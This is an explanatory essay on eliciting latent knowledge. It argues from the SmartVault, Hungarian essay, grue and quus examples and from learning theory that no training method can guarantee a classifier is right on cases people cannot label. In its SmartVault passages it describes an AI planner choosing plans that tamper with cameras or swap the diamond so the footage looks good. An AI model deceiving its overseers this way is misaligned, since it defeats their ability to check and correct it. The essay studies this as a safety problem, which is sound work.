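# Why a classifier trained on easy cases cannot be guaranteed right on every hard one

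## Easy cases, hard cases and the guarantees one might ask for

A classifier is a program that takes a case and returns one answer from a short fixed list, here YES or NO. In machine learning, people collect labelled examples instead of writing out the criteria by hand. Each example is a case with its correct answer, and a training procedure searches for a classifier that reproduces those answers. People then use the classifier on cases without labels. They could usually have labelled these cases themselves, given the time, so they can check a sample to see how often the classifier is wrong.

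That check is unavailable when people can label only the easy cases and want the classifier for the hard ones. Christiano, Cotra and Xu described this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), written for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group. They were worried about AI systems that choose plans too complicated for any person to follow. People would like to ask such a system what a plan will do, but they can supply reliable training answers only for plans simple enough to understand. Two months later, Alex Flint and colleagues responded with *Implications of automated ontology identification* (2022), which works out what would follow if some method were guaranteed to solve the problem.

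The *easy set* is a set of cases that people can label correctly, and all the training labels come from it. Flint and colleagues assume that people make no mistakes inside it and can recognise whether a given case belongs to it. It may leave out some cases that people could label, since whoever sets its limits may set them narrowly to be safe. A *hard case* is any case outside the easy set. It counts as hard because no label is available for it, even if it looks ordinary.

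### Astrology in Hungarian and a diamond in a vault

Flint and colleagues imagine a program that translates Hungarian essays into English, and a classifier that must decide whether each essay is about astrology. The program is trained on human translations with annotations that point to useful historical and linguistic sources. The easy set contains essays that use only child-level vocabulary. People can tell which of these are about astrology, and they label some of them. The classifier must then judge essays with a larger vocabulary. People can manage the translation, but they may struggle to identify the topic, because an essay can be about astrology without containing the word "astrology", and a reader may not be able to work out what a difficult text refers to. The hope is that a good translation program has to represent an essay's topic somewhere in its calculations, and that a classifier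 could find where.

The diamond example comes from Christiano and colleagues. A building called the SmartVault guards the diamond with many sensors and actuators (parts that a computer can move or switch). An AI system operates them. Its core is a predictor, a program trained to predict, from camera footage and a proposed plan, what the camera would record if the plan went ahead. The system searches for a plan whose predicted footage looks good. The footage can look equally good whether the plan keeps the diamond safe, swaps it for a fake or tampers with the camera. The classifier has to determine whether the diamond is in the vault at the end. In Flint and colleagues' version, labels exist only for plans that use a single actuator, so a plan that uses two together is already a hard case.

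Everything a classifier receives besides labels is *context*: the footage, the plan, any number of unlabelled cases, and in both examples the inner workings of another model. Flint and colleagues give the classifier a complete record of the intermediate values the predictor computes on each case, down to the activity of single artificial neurons. This record seems very useful because, as Christiano and colleagues point out, a predictor that correctly forecasts a picture of a diamond because a robber will tamper with the camera must reflect the tampering somewhere in its calculations. They call the classifier that reads those calculations a reporter.

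### Rules, and how labels strike them out

A *rule* (a hypothesis, in learning theory) is a function that gives an answer to every case, easy or hard. One rule is the true one. A trained classifier that always answers is also a rule, which may or may not be the true one.

A training procedure considers only some of the conceivable rules, called its *allowed rules*, or hypothesis class. In the Hungarian example, Flint and colleagues allow simple functions of the translation program's internal values, such as "answer YES if neuron 548 was active at any time", but they do not specify how simple the functions must be. If the limit is very strict, searching the allowed rules looks feasible, but the translation program may contain nothing that such a simple rule could use. A loose limit probably allows a good rule, but it is then doubtful that any method could find it.

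Each label eliminates the allowed rules that give a different answer for that case. The *remaining rules* fit every label so far, and learning theory calls them the version space. Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997) gives a small example in the chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*. The task is to predict whether a friend will enjoy a water sport on a given day, described by six attributes that include sky, wind and humidity. There are 96 possible days. There are 973 allowed rules, of which 972 require particular values for some attributes and ignore the rest, and one answers NO for every day. Four labelled days reduce these to six rules. For one sunny, warm day with light wind, three of the six answer YES and three answer NO.

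A single wrong label eliminates the true rule, and later correct labels cannot restore it. The argument therefore assumes an easy set that people always label correctly. This assumption is strong, but it favours the classifier, so any problem that remains cannot be blamed on careless labelling. Elimination also cannot reach the true rule if that rule was never among the allowed ones.

### Where a concept runs out

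In this debate, an *ontology* is the set of concepts a person or a model uses to describe the world. Two people can rely on experience to share a word's meaning, but meanings have to be stated mathematically for machines, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontology and Information Systems* explains. A person might keep track of whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. A predictor might have no such categories and instead record what is at each point in space. Ontology identification means finding what in the model's description corresponds to the person's concept, and it is automated when a procedure does this from labelled examples, without anybody studying the model piece by piece. Strange cases make the task less clear, because people formed their concepts in familiar situations and never had to decide exactly where they end. If a plan grinds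 the diamond to dust and leaves the dust on the floor, is the diamond in the vault? What if it lies there in two halves? Christiano and colleagues mention a robbery so slow that it barely counts as one, in which new carbon atoms replace the diamond's own, one by one, over many years. The ordinary use of "diamond" may not settle such a case.

Both groups set cases like these aside. Flint and colleagues consider only questions that have a definite answer in every case in some chosen set, and they let the designer shrink that set or reject a question that is too loosely worded. Christiano and colleagues keep to what they call the narrow version of their problem, where wrong answers are indisputably wrong. Their model case is a thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and steals the original. The footage might never show the swap, yet anyone can understand the statement that the diamond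 is gone. So a hard case need not be vague, and the interesting trouble with guarantees starts with cases that have definite answers but that people cannot label.

### Conservative and helpful

$C$ is the set of all cases, $E$ is the set of easy cases, and $B$ is the set of cases to which a classifier answers YES. Flint and colleagues call $B$ a decision boundary, although it is a region, not a line. They want $B$ to meet two conditions.

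- $B$ is *conservative* if the true answer is YES for every case in $B$. The classifier never answers YES when the truth is NO, though it may answer NO when the truth is YES.
- $B$ is *helpful* relative to $E$ if it contains at least one case outside $E$.

The definition of "conservative" treats a wrong YES as worse than a wrong NO, which makes sense for the vault. A wrong YES lets the system carry out a plan that loses the diamond, while a wrong NO only rejects a plan that would have worked. But the definition fits only questions where YES is the answer people act on. If the question were "Has anyone stolen the diamond?", the disastrous mistake would be a wrong NO.

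A classifier can easily be conservative by answering NO to everything. Then $B$ is empty and no wrong YES can occur, whatever the question. But the classifier also rejects every plan, including the ones that would have kept the diamond safe. A slightly better version passes each easy case to a person and answers NO to all the others. It is right on every easy case but still useless, because the person could have done the same without it.

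Being helpful is just as easy if nothing else is required. A classifier that answers YES to everything is helpful, but it also approves every robbery. In the discussion under *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a reply defending the definition makes the same point about dropping either requirement. A method that doesn't have to go beyond the labels can memorise them and refuse everything else, and one that doesn't have to be safe can return random noise, so the difficulty lies entirely in meeting both requirements at once.

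"Helpful" has a weaker meaning here than in ordinary speech. One correct YES to one essay with a single grown-up word in it would be enough. Flint and colleagues set the bar this low on purpose because they were looking for an impossibility result, which means more if no method can meet even a weak requirement. They did not arrive at a formal proof.

### Four guarantees

When people ask for a classifier that they can rely on past the easy set, they may have quite different things in mind. Let $t(c)$ be the correct answer to a case $c$ and $f(c)$ the classifier's answer. Some classifiers may also *abstain*, which means answering "I don't know", written $\bot$. Here are four guarantees one might want:

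1. Right on average over cases like the training cases: if a fresh case comes from the same source as the labelled ones, the chance that $f(c) \neq t(c)$ is at most some small number $\varepsilon$.
2. Right on average over the hard cases: the same, for a case drawn from outside the easy set.
3. Never wrong when it answers: for every case $c$, either $f(c) = t(c)$ or $f(c) = \bot$.
4. Right everywhere: $f(c) = t(c)$ for every case $c$.

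A classifier can be right on every case by luck. A training method guarantees this only if it produces such a classifier whatever the correct answers to the hard cases turn out to be, as long as those answers are compatible with the labels and the context.

Machine learning ordinarily aims for classifiers that are right on average over cases like the training cases, and people can test for this. They set aside, say, a thousand labelled child-level essays, chosen at random, and train on the rest. If the classifier then makes no mistakes on the thousand, they can be about 95% confident that its error rate on such essays is below 0.3%. The test covers only such essays, so a classifier that was perfect on child-level Hungarian but guessed at random on everything else would also pass.

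Being right on average over the hard cases is closer to what people want, but they have no labels to measure it with, so confidence in it has to come from assumptions about how the easy and hard cases are related. Even a guaranteed high average may not be enough for the vault, because the system there searches for plans that the classifier approves. If only a hundred of a million hard plans keep the diamond safe, a classifier that is right 99.9% of the time on both good and bad plans approves nearly all of the hundred good plans and about a thousand bad ones. Roughly ten out of eleven approved plans then lose the diamond. Christiano and colleagues therefore work with the worst case and give up a training strategy as soon as they can describe one coherent situation in which it fails. They also do this because a method that works for AI at human level may break down soon afterwards, perhaps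 with little warning.

A classifier that is never wrong when it answers would be safe to search against. A classifier that always abstains meets this guarantee trivially, so what matters is how many cases a classifier can answer while meeting it. The guarantee is closely related to the conservative decision boundary. Replacing each NO from a conservative classifier with an abstention ($\bot$) gives a classifier that is never wrong when it answers. Conversely, replacing each $\bot$ with NO gives a conservative classifier, but loses the distinction between cases where the answer really is NO and cases where the classifier couldn't tell.

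No method can in general give the remaining guarantee, which is being right on every case. Textbooks nevertheless describe it as the aim. *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* defines the learner's goal as a hypothesis that matches the true one on every case, then states that a learning algorithm can at best guarantee a match on the training examples. Flawless labels and perfectly definite questions do not remove the obstacle, because two different answers to a hard case can each be consistent with every label and all of the context.

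## The argument from two settings with the same labels and different answers

Flint and colleagues considered what would happen if a training method always found a classifier that is both conservative and helpful. Any YES the classifier gave to a hard case would be correct, so people could add that case to the labels and run the method again on the larger easy set, collecting new sensor data if needed. If the method never got stuck, it would end up right on every case, after starting from some child-level essays. Flint and colleagues found this hard to believe and took it as a sign that no such method exists, but they could not show that the repetition would ever finish.

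A commenter on their post proposed a deliberately silly improvement. The easy set contains simple essays of fewer than 100,000 characters. If an essay is too long and ends in a blank space, the classifier deletes the space and tries again. The first round brings in some essays that are one character too long, the second some that are two characters too long, and so on. Each round adds a few correct answers. After infinitely many rounds, the classifier ignores blank spaces at the end of an essay, but it is no better at recognising astrology than at the start.

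The same commenter suggested dropping the repetition and arguing from two *settings*. A setting is one complete way the truth could be, with a correct answer for every case (logicians would call it a model). Suppose settings A and B have the same labels and context but different correct answers for some hard case $x$. The classifier receives the same information in both, so no method can be right about $x$ in both.

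### The proof

Let $e$ be the evidence, meaning all the labels and all the context. A method $M$ takes $e$ and a case $x$ and returns an answer, $M(e, x)$. "Method" here includes the choice of network, the training procedure, any later retraining and any rules of thumb the designers built in.

1. A and B supply the same evidence $e$.
2. The correct answer to $x$ is YES in A and NO in B.
3. The method receives the same inputs in both settings, so $M(e, x)$ is the same answer in both.
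4. If that answer is YES, the method is wrong in B. If it is NO, the method is wrong in A.

So if both settings are possible, no method that always answers can guarantee being right everywhere. A method that may abstain, and must never be wrong when it answers, must output $\bot$ at $x$. A conservative method that cannot abstain must answer NO, which is a mistake in A, but the definition of "conservative" permits it.

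Step 3 assumes that the method has no randomness in it, and real training usually has some, for instance in the starting values of a network. Let the method answer YES at $x$ with probability $p$ and NO with probability $1-p$. These probabilities are also the same in both settings. The method errs with probability $1-p$ in A and $p$ in B, and

$$\max(p,\ 1-p) \geq \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A method that must answer at $x$ minimizes its worst-case error across the two settings by tossing a fair coin. A method that is allowed to abstain can also do so at random. If it answers YES with probability $q$, NO with probability $r$ and otherwise abstains, it errs with probability $r$ in A and $q$ in B. To keep both errors at or below $\varepsilon$, it can answer at most $2\varepsilon$ of the time. For example, keeping the chance of error at $x$ to 1% in either setting requires abstaining there at least 98%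 of the time.

Several people in the discussion put the point in terms of information: extrapolation cannot create any. One of them argued that once a method has drawn every conclusion the labels support, new examples generated from those conclusions cannot improve on them. The post's defenders answered that nobody knows how much the original labels already contain, so the repeated rounds might merely be the steps of one long calculation. The two settings make this dispute more exact. Since A and B both lead to the evidence $e$ with certainty, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence) gives

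$$\frac{P(A \mid e)}{P(B \mid e)} = \frac{P(e \mid A)}{P(e \mid B)} \cdot \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

The evidence may rule out many other settings, but it does not change the odds between A and B. Any preference for A over B at the end of the calculation was there at the start, however long the calculation runs.

Combining classifiers doesn't solve this either. One proposal in the thread was to train several classifiers, each 99% safe, and accept a YES only when all of them agree, which would raise the safety to 99.9%. That figure depends on the classifiers making mistakes independently. Another commenter described an infinite collection of different classifiers, each 99% safe, that are together still only 99% safe because they all fail on the same cases. The commenter who made the proposal wanted to give each classifier different sensors, such as cameras for one and microphones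 for another. That could help with $x$ only if some sensor gives a different reading in A than in B, in which case the context was not the same in both.

### Two actuators and four plans

The smallest worked example in the discussion has four states, $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. It fits a version of the SmartVault with only two actuators, each on or off, where people can label the plans that use at most one actuator. Suppose the first actuator opens the inner door and the second opens the outer door. The diamond stays where it is if either door is shut, but if both are open, whether it stays depends on whether the lock on the display case works.

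| Plan | Setting A (the lock works) | Setting B (the lock is broken) |
|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ both doors shut | safe | safe |
| $(1,0)$ inner door open | safe | safe |
| $(0,1)$ outer door open | safe | safe |
| $(1,1)$ both doors open | safe | not safe |

The doors and the lock are only an illustration. In the original example, the method receives only two lists, one of states known to be safe and one of states known to be unsafe. It must return a longer list of safe states whenever a correct one exists, and "all done" otherwise. Here the first list holds three states and the second is empty. In setting A, all four states are safe, so the method must return all four. Setting B supplies the same two lists, so the method again returns all four states, including one that is unsafe in B. If it returns "all done" for these lists instead, it fails the requirement in A, so no method can meet the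 requirement in both settings.

The promise is demanding because the method must extend the list whenever possible. A method that may stop early can return "all done" in both settings and never approve anything unsafe, but it would then also never approve the plan with both doors open, even in a vault where that plan is harmless.

As actuators are added, the number of hard plans grows much faster than the number of easy ones. Twenty two-position actuators allow 1,048,576 plans, of which only 21 use at most one actuator. If nothing is known about how actuators interact, each of the other 1,048,555 plans has its own pair of settings that share the same easy labels but differ on whether that plan is safe. If the designers instead assume that actuators never interact, so that a plan is safe whenever each of its actuators is safe alone, they rule out Setting B. Once people have found all 21 easy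 plans safe, the assumption implies that every other plan is safe too. In a vault where the lock is in fact broken, a classifier built on this assumption would approve opening both doors.

The commenter who constructed the four-state example acknowledged that someone could argue the observations are, in practice, detailed enough to rule out all but one possible world, but that would be a different argument from the claim that a method can always extend its answers safely.

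### A pair for the Hungarian essays

We can also build a pair of settings for a task with plenty of data, so the argument isn't limited to tiny examples like the one with four abstract states. Suppose an old Hungarian essay praises a village "sky-reader", whose advice on when to sow nobody dared to ignore. The essay never explains what a sky-reader did, because its first readers all knew. In setting A, sky-readers based their advice on the positions of the planets, and the essay is about astrology. In setting B, they based it on the clouds and the wind, and the essay is about weather forecasting. The question of what the essay is about has a definite answer in each setting.

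The essay is a hard case because the word "sky-reader" is outside the child-level vocabulary. We assume that no easy essay depends on what sky-readers did, so people give the easy essays the same labels in A and B, however many they label. The context can also be the same. Human translators write "sky-reader" in English in both settings, so the translation program trains on the same pairs of texts, ends up with the same internal values, and does the same calculation on this essay. Even a classifier with a complete record of that calculation receives the same input in both settings.

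A small change to the evidence would put this pair outside the proof. If the translation program's annotations pointed to a parish record of a sky-reader drawing up charts of the planets, A and B would no longer supply the same evidence. A method could then be right in both settings, though a particular classifier might or might not use the record well.

The sky-reader pair varies the world and keeps the question fixed, but a pair can also vary the question instead. Suppose the classifier receives only labelled essays, without the question "Is this essay about astrology?" Then people could have meant "Is it about astrology?" or "Is it about astrology and written in child-level vocabulary?" The labels fit both equally well because the two questions have the same answer for every easy essay, but their answers differ for every hard essay about astrology. The second question is odd and nobody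 would ask it, but the labels don't show that, so a method that rejects it has to do so on other grounds.

### A missing guarantee and an actual mistake

If the lock works, a classifier that approves the plan with both doors open is right. It may be right about every other plan too, so that someone who could check all its answers would find no mistake. This is consistent with the proof, because each setting has a classifier that is right everywhere in it. In A that classifier answers YES at $x$, and in B it answers NO. The proof shows that no single method can be right in both settings when the evidence is the same. A method can therefore lack a guarantee without failing, if it would give a wrong answer in some setting that nobody has ruled out but gives none in the actual one.

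The proof also doesn't show how common mistakes are. A pair of settings shows only that a mistake is possible on one case, which might be one in a billion, and setting B might be very improbable. A reply in the thread objected that the same reasoning would make statistical learning impossible, which it plainly isn't. That is a good objection to using the proof to predict how often a classifier will be wrong. It is a much weaker objection to the claim about guarantees, since people who train a classifier to tell cats from dogs don't usually promise that it will never be wrong.

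The argument depends heavily on which settings count as possible. Both A and B have to be *admissible*, meaning consistent with the evidence and with all the assumptions allowed in the guarantee. Assuming a working lock rules out setting B, but the guarantee then covers only vaults with working locks, and its value depends on whether this vault has one. Ruling out more possibilities does not always help. In the water-sport example, the few remaining rules were still evenly split over one of the days, so any rule from one side can be paired with any rule from the other to give an A and a B.

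A single pair also does not rule out the weak guarantee that Flint and colleagues were studying, that a method be both conservative and helpful. The method has to avoid answering YES to $x$, but it can answer YES to some other hard case if the answer there is YES in every admissible setting with the same evidence. Ruling out the weak guarantee would require a pair for every hard case whose answer is YES, so that no safe YES is left outside the easy set. The four-state example meets this condition because it has only one hard case, but nobody in the discussion showed that realistic tasks meet it.

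### Goodman's emeralds

Philosophers were arguing about such pairs long before anyone trained a classifier. Nelson Goodman raised the problem in 1946 and gave it its best-known form in his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), where he called it "the new riddle of induction". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) quotes the central definition, which introduces an artificial colour word, *grue*. For some chosen future time $T$, a thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before $T$, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before $T$. An emerald does not have to change colour at $T$ to be grue, although people often misread the definition that way.

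Suppose that every emerald examined so far has been green. Then every one has also been grue, so the observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". The two hypotheses imply different colors for every emerald that nobody examines before $T$. The examined emeralds correspond to the easy set. In setting A all emeralds are green, in setting B all emeralds are grue, and $x$ is an emerald still in the ground at $T$. The answer to "Is it green?" is YES in A and NO in B.

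For any classifier, we can construct a second rule that gives the same answers as the true rule on the easy set and the opposite answers everywhere else. If this second rule is allowed, and no context counts against it, then two settings disagree on every hard case, and even Flint and colleagues' weak guarantee is impossible. Any guarantee about hard cases therefore requires a reason to exclude the second rule.

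Goodman held that we cannot tell that our predictions will come true. His riddle is about something weaker than a guarantee, which is why the green emeralds support one prediction and not the other. In the lecture from which the chapter comes, he told the audience that every word they had heard so far had come before the lecture's final sentence. This gave them no reason to expect that every word they would ever hear from him would come before that sentence. Goodman argued that logical form alone cannot separate the regularities that support their own continuation from those that don't, since "all emeralds are grue" has the same form as "all emeralds are green".

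The date in the definition of "grue" is not a reason to reject the word, because which words need a date in their definitions depends on which words we start with. Let *bleen* apply to things examined before $T$ that are blue, and to other things that are green. A person who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before $T$, and otherwise bleen". Goodman's claim is therefore stronger than the conclusion of the two-settings proof. He argues that the evidence, considered purely by its logical form, does not even favour A, whereas the proof shows only that the evidence does not guarantee A.

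Goodman's own solution is based on the history of language. People have used "green" many times to generalise from things they had examined to things they had not, and they have hardly ever used "grue" that way. He calls a word *entrenched* if people have often generalised with it. When two generalisations fit the evidence equally well but conflict about new cases, he chooses the one whose word is much better entrenched.

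Entrenchment is a fairly attractive account of how people choose between predictions, but it can't tell A from B, because the history of the word "green" is the same in both settings. It belongs in the method $M$, where it makes the method predict green in both settings, which is right in A and wrong in B. Entrenchment also gives little help with rules like "answer YES if neuron 548 was active at any time", which have no history. Goodman lets a new word inherit the entrenchment of an old one that applies to exactly the same things, but nobody knows whether a neuron in a translation program matches "about astrology" on the hard essays.

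Formal learning theory, the mathematical study of which methods eventually reach the truth, offers another reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two rules for predicting the colour of emeralds when either all are green or all are grue for some time $T$. The natural rule predicts green until a blue emerald turns up, then switches to the version of "grue" that fits, so it settles on the truth whichever possibility is actual. The "gruesome" rule keeps predicting that the next emerald will be blue, so it never settles on the truth if all emeralds are green. The comparison favours the natural rule without assuming that "grue" is a defective word or that grue emeralds are unlikely. But it depends on the list of possibilities, and with some other lists, the same kind of analysis favours predicting grue.

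This is a good reply to Goodman, but it doesn't carry over to hard cases. The natural rule is still wrong if the emeralds are grue and $T$ has not yet come. The error is corrected when someone eventually finds a blue emerald. A classifier's errors on hard cases can't be corrected this way, because by definition no label for those cases is available. Even with emeralds, the rule is only guaranteed to be right eventually, and its users may never be certain that it has reached that point.

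### Kripke's sums

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises the same problem about the meaning of a plus sign instead of the colour of stones. Kripke drew the argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later writings without quite attributing it to Wittgenstein or adopting it himself. He described it as "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein*).

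Imagine someone who has added many pairs of numbers, all of them smaller than 57, and who now meets "68 + 57" for the first time. The obvious answer is 125. A sceptic suggests that the answer should be 5, because in all those earlier sums the person used "+" to mean *quus*. Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, writes the function as

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both less than } 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

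Every earlier sum is correct for both plus and quus. In *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, Verheggen presents the sceptic as asking what makes the person so sure they meant plus and not quus. The person cannot answer that they meant to go on applying the same function as before, because the sceptic is asking which function that was.

This example closely matches the two settings. The earlier sums are the labelled cases, and $x$ is "68 + 57". The correct answer is 125 in A, where the person meant plus, and 5 in B, where the person meant quus. There are more than two possible answers, but this doesn't affect the proof. This pair resembles the one about essays in child-level vocabulary, since the facts of arithmetic are the same in both settings and only the intended question differs.

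Kripke's sceptic can make the same argument about a procedure. Suppose the person didn't rely on examples alone, but learned to put two heaps of marbles together and count the result. The person has also applied the word "count" only finitely many times, so it might have meant *quount*, which is the same as counting unless one of the original heaps had 57 or more marbles in it, in which case the result is 5. Any further instruction consists of more words, which the sceptic can also reinterpret. Giving a classifier a careful statement of the question raises the same problem, because whether the statement excludes an odd rule depends on how its words apply to hard cases.

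Up to this point the sceptic might only be describing ignorance, as with the lock, where there is a fact but the person lacks the evidence for it. Kripke's sceptic goes further. He allows the person to consult a complete record of their past behaviour and of everything that ever went through their mind, and argues that even this would not determine whether they meant plus or quus. He concludes that there is no fact about which function they meant. *Some oddities in Kripke's Wittgenstein on rules and private language* notes that Kripke calls this a new form of scepticism, perhaps the most original in the history of philosophy, but also compares it to the work of Goodman, Quine and Hume, sometimes so closely that it is hard to see what is new. The claim that there is no fact does seem to go beyond the riddle of the emeralds, since nobody examining green emeralds doubts that the ones still in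 the ground have a colour.

The two-settings proof does not need the strong conclusion of Kripke's sceptic. It assumes that $x$ has one correct answer in A and a different one in B, and shows only that a method with the same evidence in both cannot always give the correct answer. If the sceptic were right about a question, there would be no correct answer at $x$, and a guarantee of correctness would make no sense. The sceptical conclusion would therefore undermine one of the proof's assumptions. The quus example can support the proof only if it is used without that conclusion.

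Many philosophers have tried to supply the missing fact. An obvious candidate is the person's disposition, meaning what they would have answered if asked. Even before seeing "68 + 57", the person was disposed to answer 125. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three of Kripke's objections to this view. First, dispositions are finite and addition is not. Some numbers are so long that anyone would die before reading them out, so there is no answer the person would have given. Second, people make systematic errors. Someone who regularly forgets to carry a digit is disposed to give wrong sums, and if dispositions fixed the meaning, those sums would be correct answers to some other function. Third, meaning plus is supposed to settle what a person *ought* to answer, and a disposition only settles what they *would* answer. The same objection would apply to treating a trained classifier's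 answers on hard cases as correct by definition. The classifier's disposition at $x$ settles what it would answer there, but not whether the diamond was in the vault, which is what people wanted to know.

Kripke's own response, which he calls a sceptical solution, appeals to the community instead of a fact inside the person. The community counts someone as meaning plus when their answers agree with everyone else's often enough, and corrects or excludes them when they don't. Wright (1984) accepts that something like this may rescue a thinner notion of correct and incorrect usage, but he thinks a community is ultimately no more able than a lone speaker to provide a meaning that fixes the answer to every new case in advance. One reason to think so is that even a million people have done only finitely many sums, and some function like quus, with a larger number in place of 57, fits all of them.

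The thinner notion is good enough for "68 + 57", because other people in the community can do the sum and will object to anyone who answers 5. On a hard case, nobody can supply the answer that would show someone is following a different rule, so a whole community might agree on every label without ever finding out whether its members meant the same thing.

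## The reply that learning works because some rules are likelier than others

In the discussion under *Implications of automated ontology identification*, one of the post's authors answered the argument from two settings with an example. Someone who trains a classifier on labelled pictures of cats and dogs might have had a slightly different question in mind, one with the same answers for those pictures and different answers for others, yet in practice the classifier learns to tell cats from dogs. The author added that people pick up concepts from one another after very few examples, and that we can often see that somebody has "got it" and trust them with the concept from then on. If the two-settings proof implied that none of this could happen, the proof would have to contain a mistake.

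The proof does not imply this, because a working cat-and-dog classifier satisfies a different guarantee from the one the proof rules out. Learning theory precisely defines the guarantee that the classifier satisfies.

### What statistical learning promises

The guarantee is that a classifier will be *probably approximately correct*, a notion that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Valiant and Vapnik. Suppose a process draws $m$ cases independently at random, and people label them correctly. A rule's *error* is the chance that it mislabels the next case drawn. Let $H$ be a finite set of allowed rules, and assume that it contains the true one, which is called realizability. The learner returns any rule in $H$ that fits all $m$ labels.

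Consider a bad rule, with an error above $\varepsilon$. Each labelled case has a chance of more than $\varepsilon$ of exposing it, so it survives all $m$ cases with a probability of at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are no more than $|H|$ bad rules, so the chance that even one of them survives is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. This is no greater than $\delta$ if

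$$m \geq \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For a million rules and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$, the formula gives 1,843 examples. With that many labels, there is at least a 99% chance that every remaining rule is right on at least 99% of fresh cases, so it doesn't matter which one the learner picks. The formula depends on the logarithm of the number of allowed rules, so a trillion rules would need only 3,224 examples.

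The true rule may not be among the allowed ones. For that case, *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a bound for *empirical risk minimization*, which picks the allowed rule with the fewest mistakes on $n$ examples. On average, the chosen rule's error exceeds that of the best allowed rule by at most $\sqrt{\ln|H|/(2n)}$, where $|H|$ is the number of allowed rules. With a million rules and 1,843 examples, the bound is about six percentage points. Lowering it to one point takes roughly 69,000 examples.

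Both results hold however the process distributes its cases, but they only apply to cases from that process. If all the labels come from the easy set, the process never produces a hard case, and a rule that is wrong on every hard case can have an error of zero. "About astrology" and "about astrology and written in child-level vocabulary" could both be among the million allowed rules. Both would fit any number of labelled child-level essays, and the theorem would correctly imply that either will do well on the next one. Even if the process did produce a particular hard case $x$ once in ten thousand draws, a classifier with an error of 1% could get $x$ wrong every time.

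So the theory leads us to expect a cat-and-dog classifier to succeed, as long as the new pictures come from the same sort of source as the old ones. This success doesn't conflict with the two-settings proof, which concerns a single case that may have little or no weight in the average. The reply in the thread also moved towards an average, by suggesting a measure on the set of cases so that a classifier could be guaranteed to answer some percentage of the remaining ones correctly. Such a guarantee for hard cases needs a reason to think that rules which do well on the easy set also do well outside it, and the bound doesn't provide one.

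### Why a learner needs a preference

If a learner allows every conceivable rule, the true rule is certain to be among them, but the rules that fit the labels split evenly between YES and NO on every unlabelled day. The water-sport example in *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* has 96 possible days, so there are $2^{96}$ conceivable rules, or about $8 \times 10^{28}$. The example allows only 973 of them, a restriction so severe that none can express even "the sky is sunny or cloudy". If the learner allows all $2^{96}$ instead, then for each rule that fits the labels and answers YES on a given unlabelled day, there is another that answers NO on that day and gives the same answers on every other day. The second rule also fits the labels, so the rules form pairs and exactly half of them answer YES.

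More labels don't help, because even after 95 labelled days, two rules remain, and they disagree about the last day. The same problem appears in the formula for $m$, which requires 7,115 labelled draws for $2^{96}$ rules and the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, although there are only 96 different days to draw from.

The textbook concludes that a learner with no prior assumptions has no rational basis for classifying a case it has not seen. It defines a learner's *inductive bias* as a minimal set of assumptions that, together with the labeled cases, would make its answers follow logically. Every learner that classifies unlabeled cases has such a bias, so the term is not a criticism, and people can only argue about whether the bias suits the problem.

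Wolpert (1996) used this observation to compare learning methods in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. The results became known as the *no-free-lunch theorems*. Suppose three plans for the vault have no labels. There are eight possible combinations of correct answers. The table compares a classifier that approves all three plans with one that approves only the first.

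| Correct answers | Error of YES, YES, YES | Error of YES, NO, NO |
|---|---|---|
| YES, YES, YES | 0 | 2/3 |
| YES, YES, NO | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| YES, NO, YES | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| NO, YES, YES | 1/3 | 1 |
| YES, NO, NO | 2/3 | 0 |
| NO, YES, NO | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| NO, NO, YES | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| NO, NO, NO | 1 | 1/3 |

Each column contains one 0, three entries of 1/3, three of 2/3 and one 1, so its average is one half. Any other set of three answers would give the same numbers in a different order. This holds however the classifier arrived at its answers and however many other plans people labelled first.

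Wolpert's general result is that, loosely speaking, for any two learning methods, the first does better on unseen cases under as many possible truths as the second does. This holds even for absurd methods. In *cross-validation*, people train several methods on part of the labelled data and keep the one that does best on the rest. *Anti-cross-validation*, which keeps the one that does worst, does equally well on unseen cases over all possible truths.

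These results count errors only on cases outside the training data, while the bound in the last section counts errors on all cases from the process that generates the training data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that the two measures often nearly coincide in practice. But when all the labels come from the easy set, the measures can differ as much as possible, because that process never produces a hard case and so every hard case is outside the training data.

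### How much the no-free-lunch theorems assume

The average of one half depends on counting all eight sets of answers equally, and critics of the theorems have focused on this assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote an early response by Rao and colleagues (1995), who wrote that equal counting describes "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". Someone in such a universe who had found a thousand plans safe would still give the next plan even odds of being safe, so it is unsurprising that all methods are equally good there.

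Wolpert answered that there are many ways to give some possible truths more weight than others, and that as many of these weightings favour one method as the other. He argued that people who think the actual world favours their method must therefore show that it does. In a later chapter, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he described equal weighting as a tool for proving results about other weightings, and denied that he was recommending it as a description of the world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that counting the weightings equally repeats the unexplained assumption made in counting the possible truths equally, and that Wolpert is the one who must justify it.

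They seem right about this, in which case the theorems can't be used to work out how often a classifier will fail in our world. But a weaker statement still holds without any weights. For any method that takes only data, there is some possible truth for which it does badly while another method does well. This is close to the two-settings proof, which also uses no probabilities over the settings.

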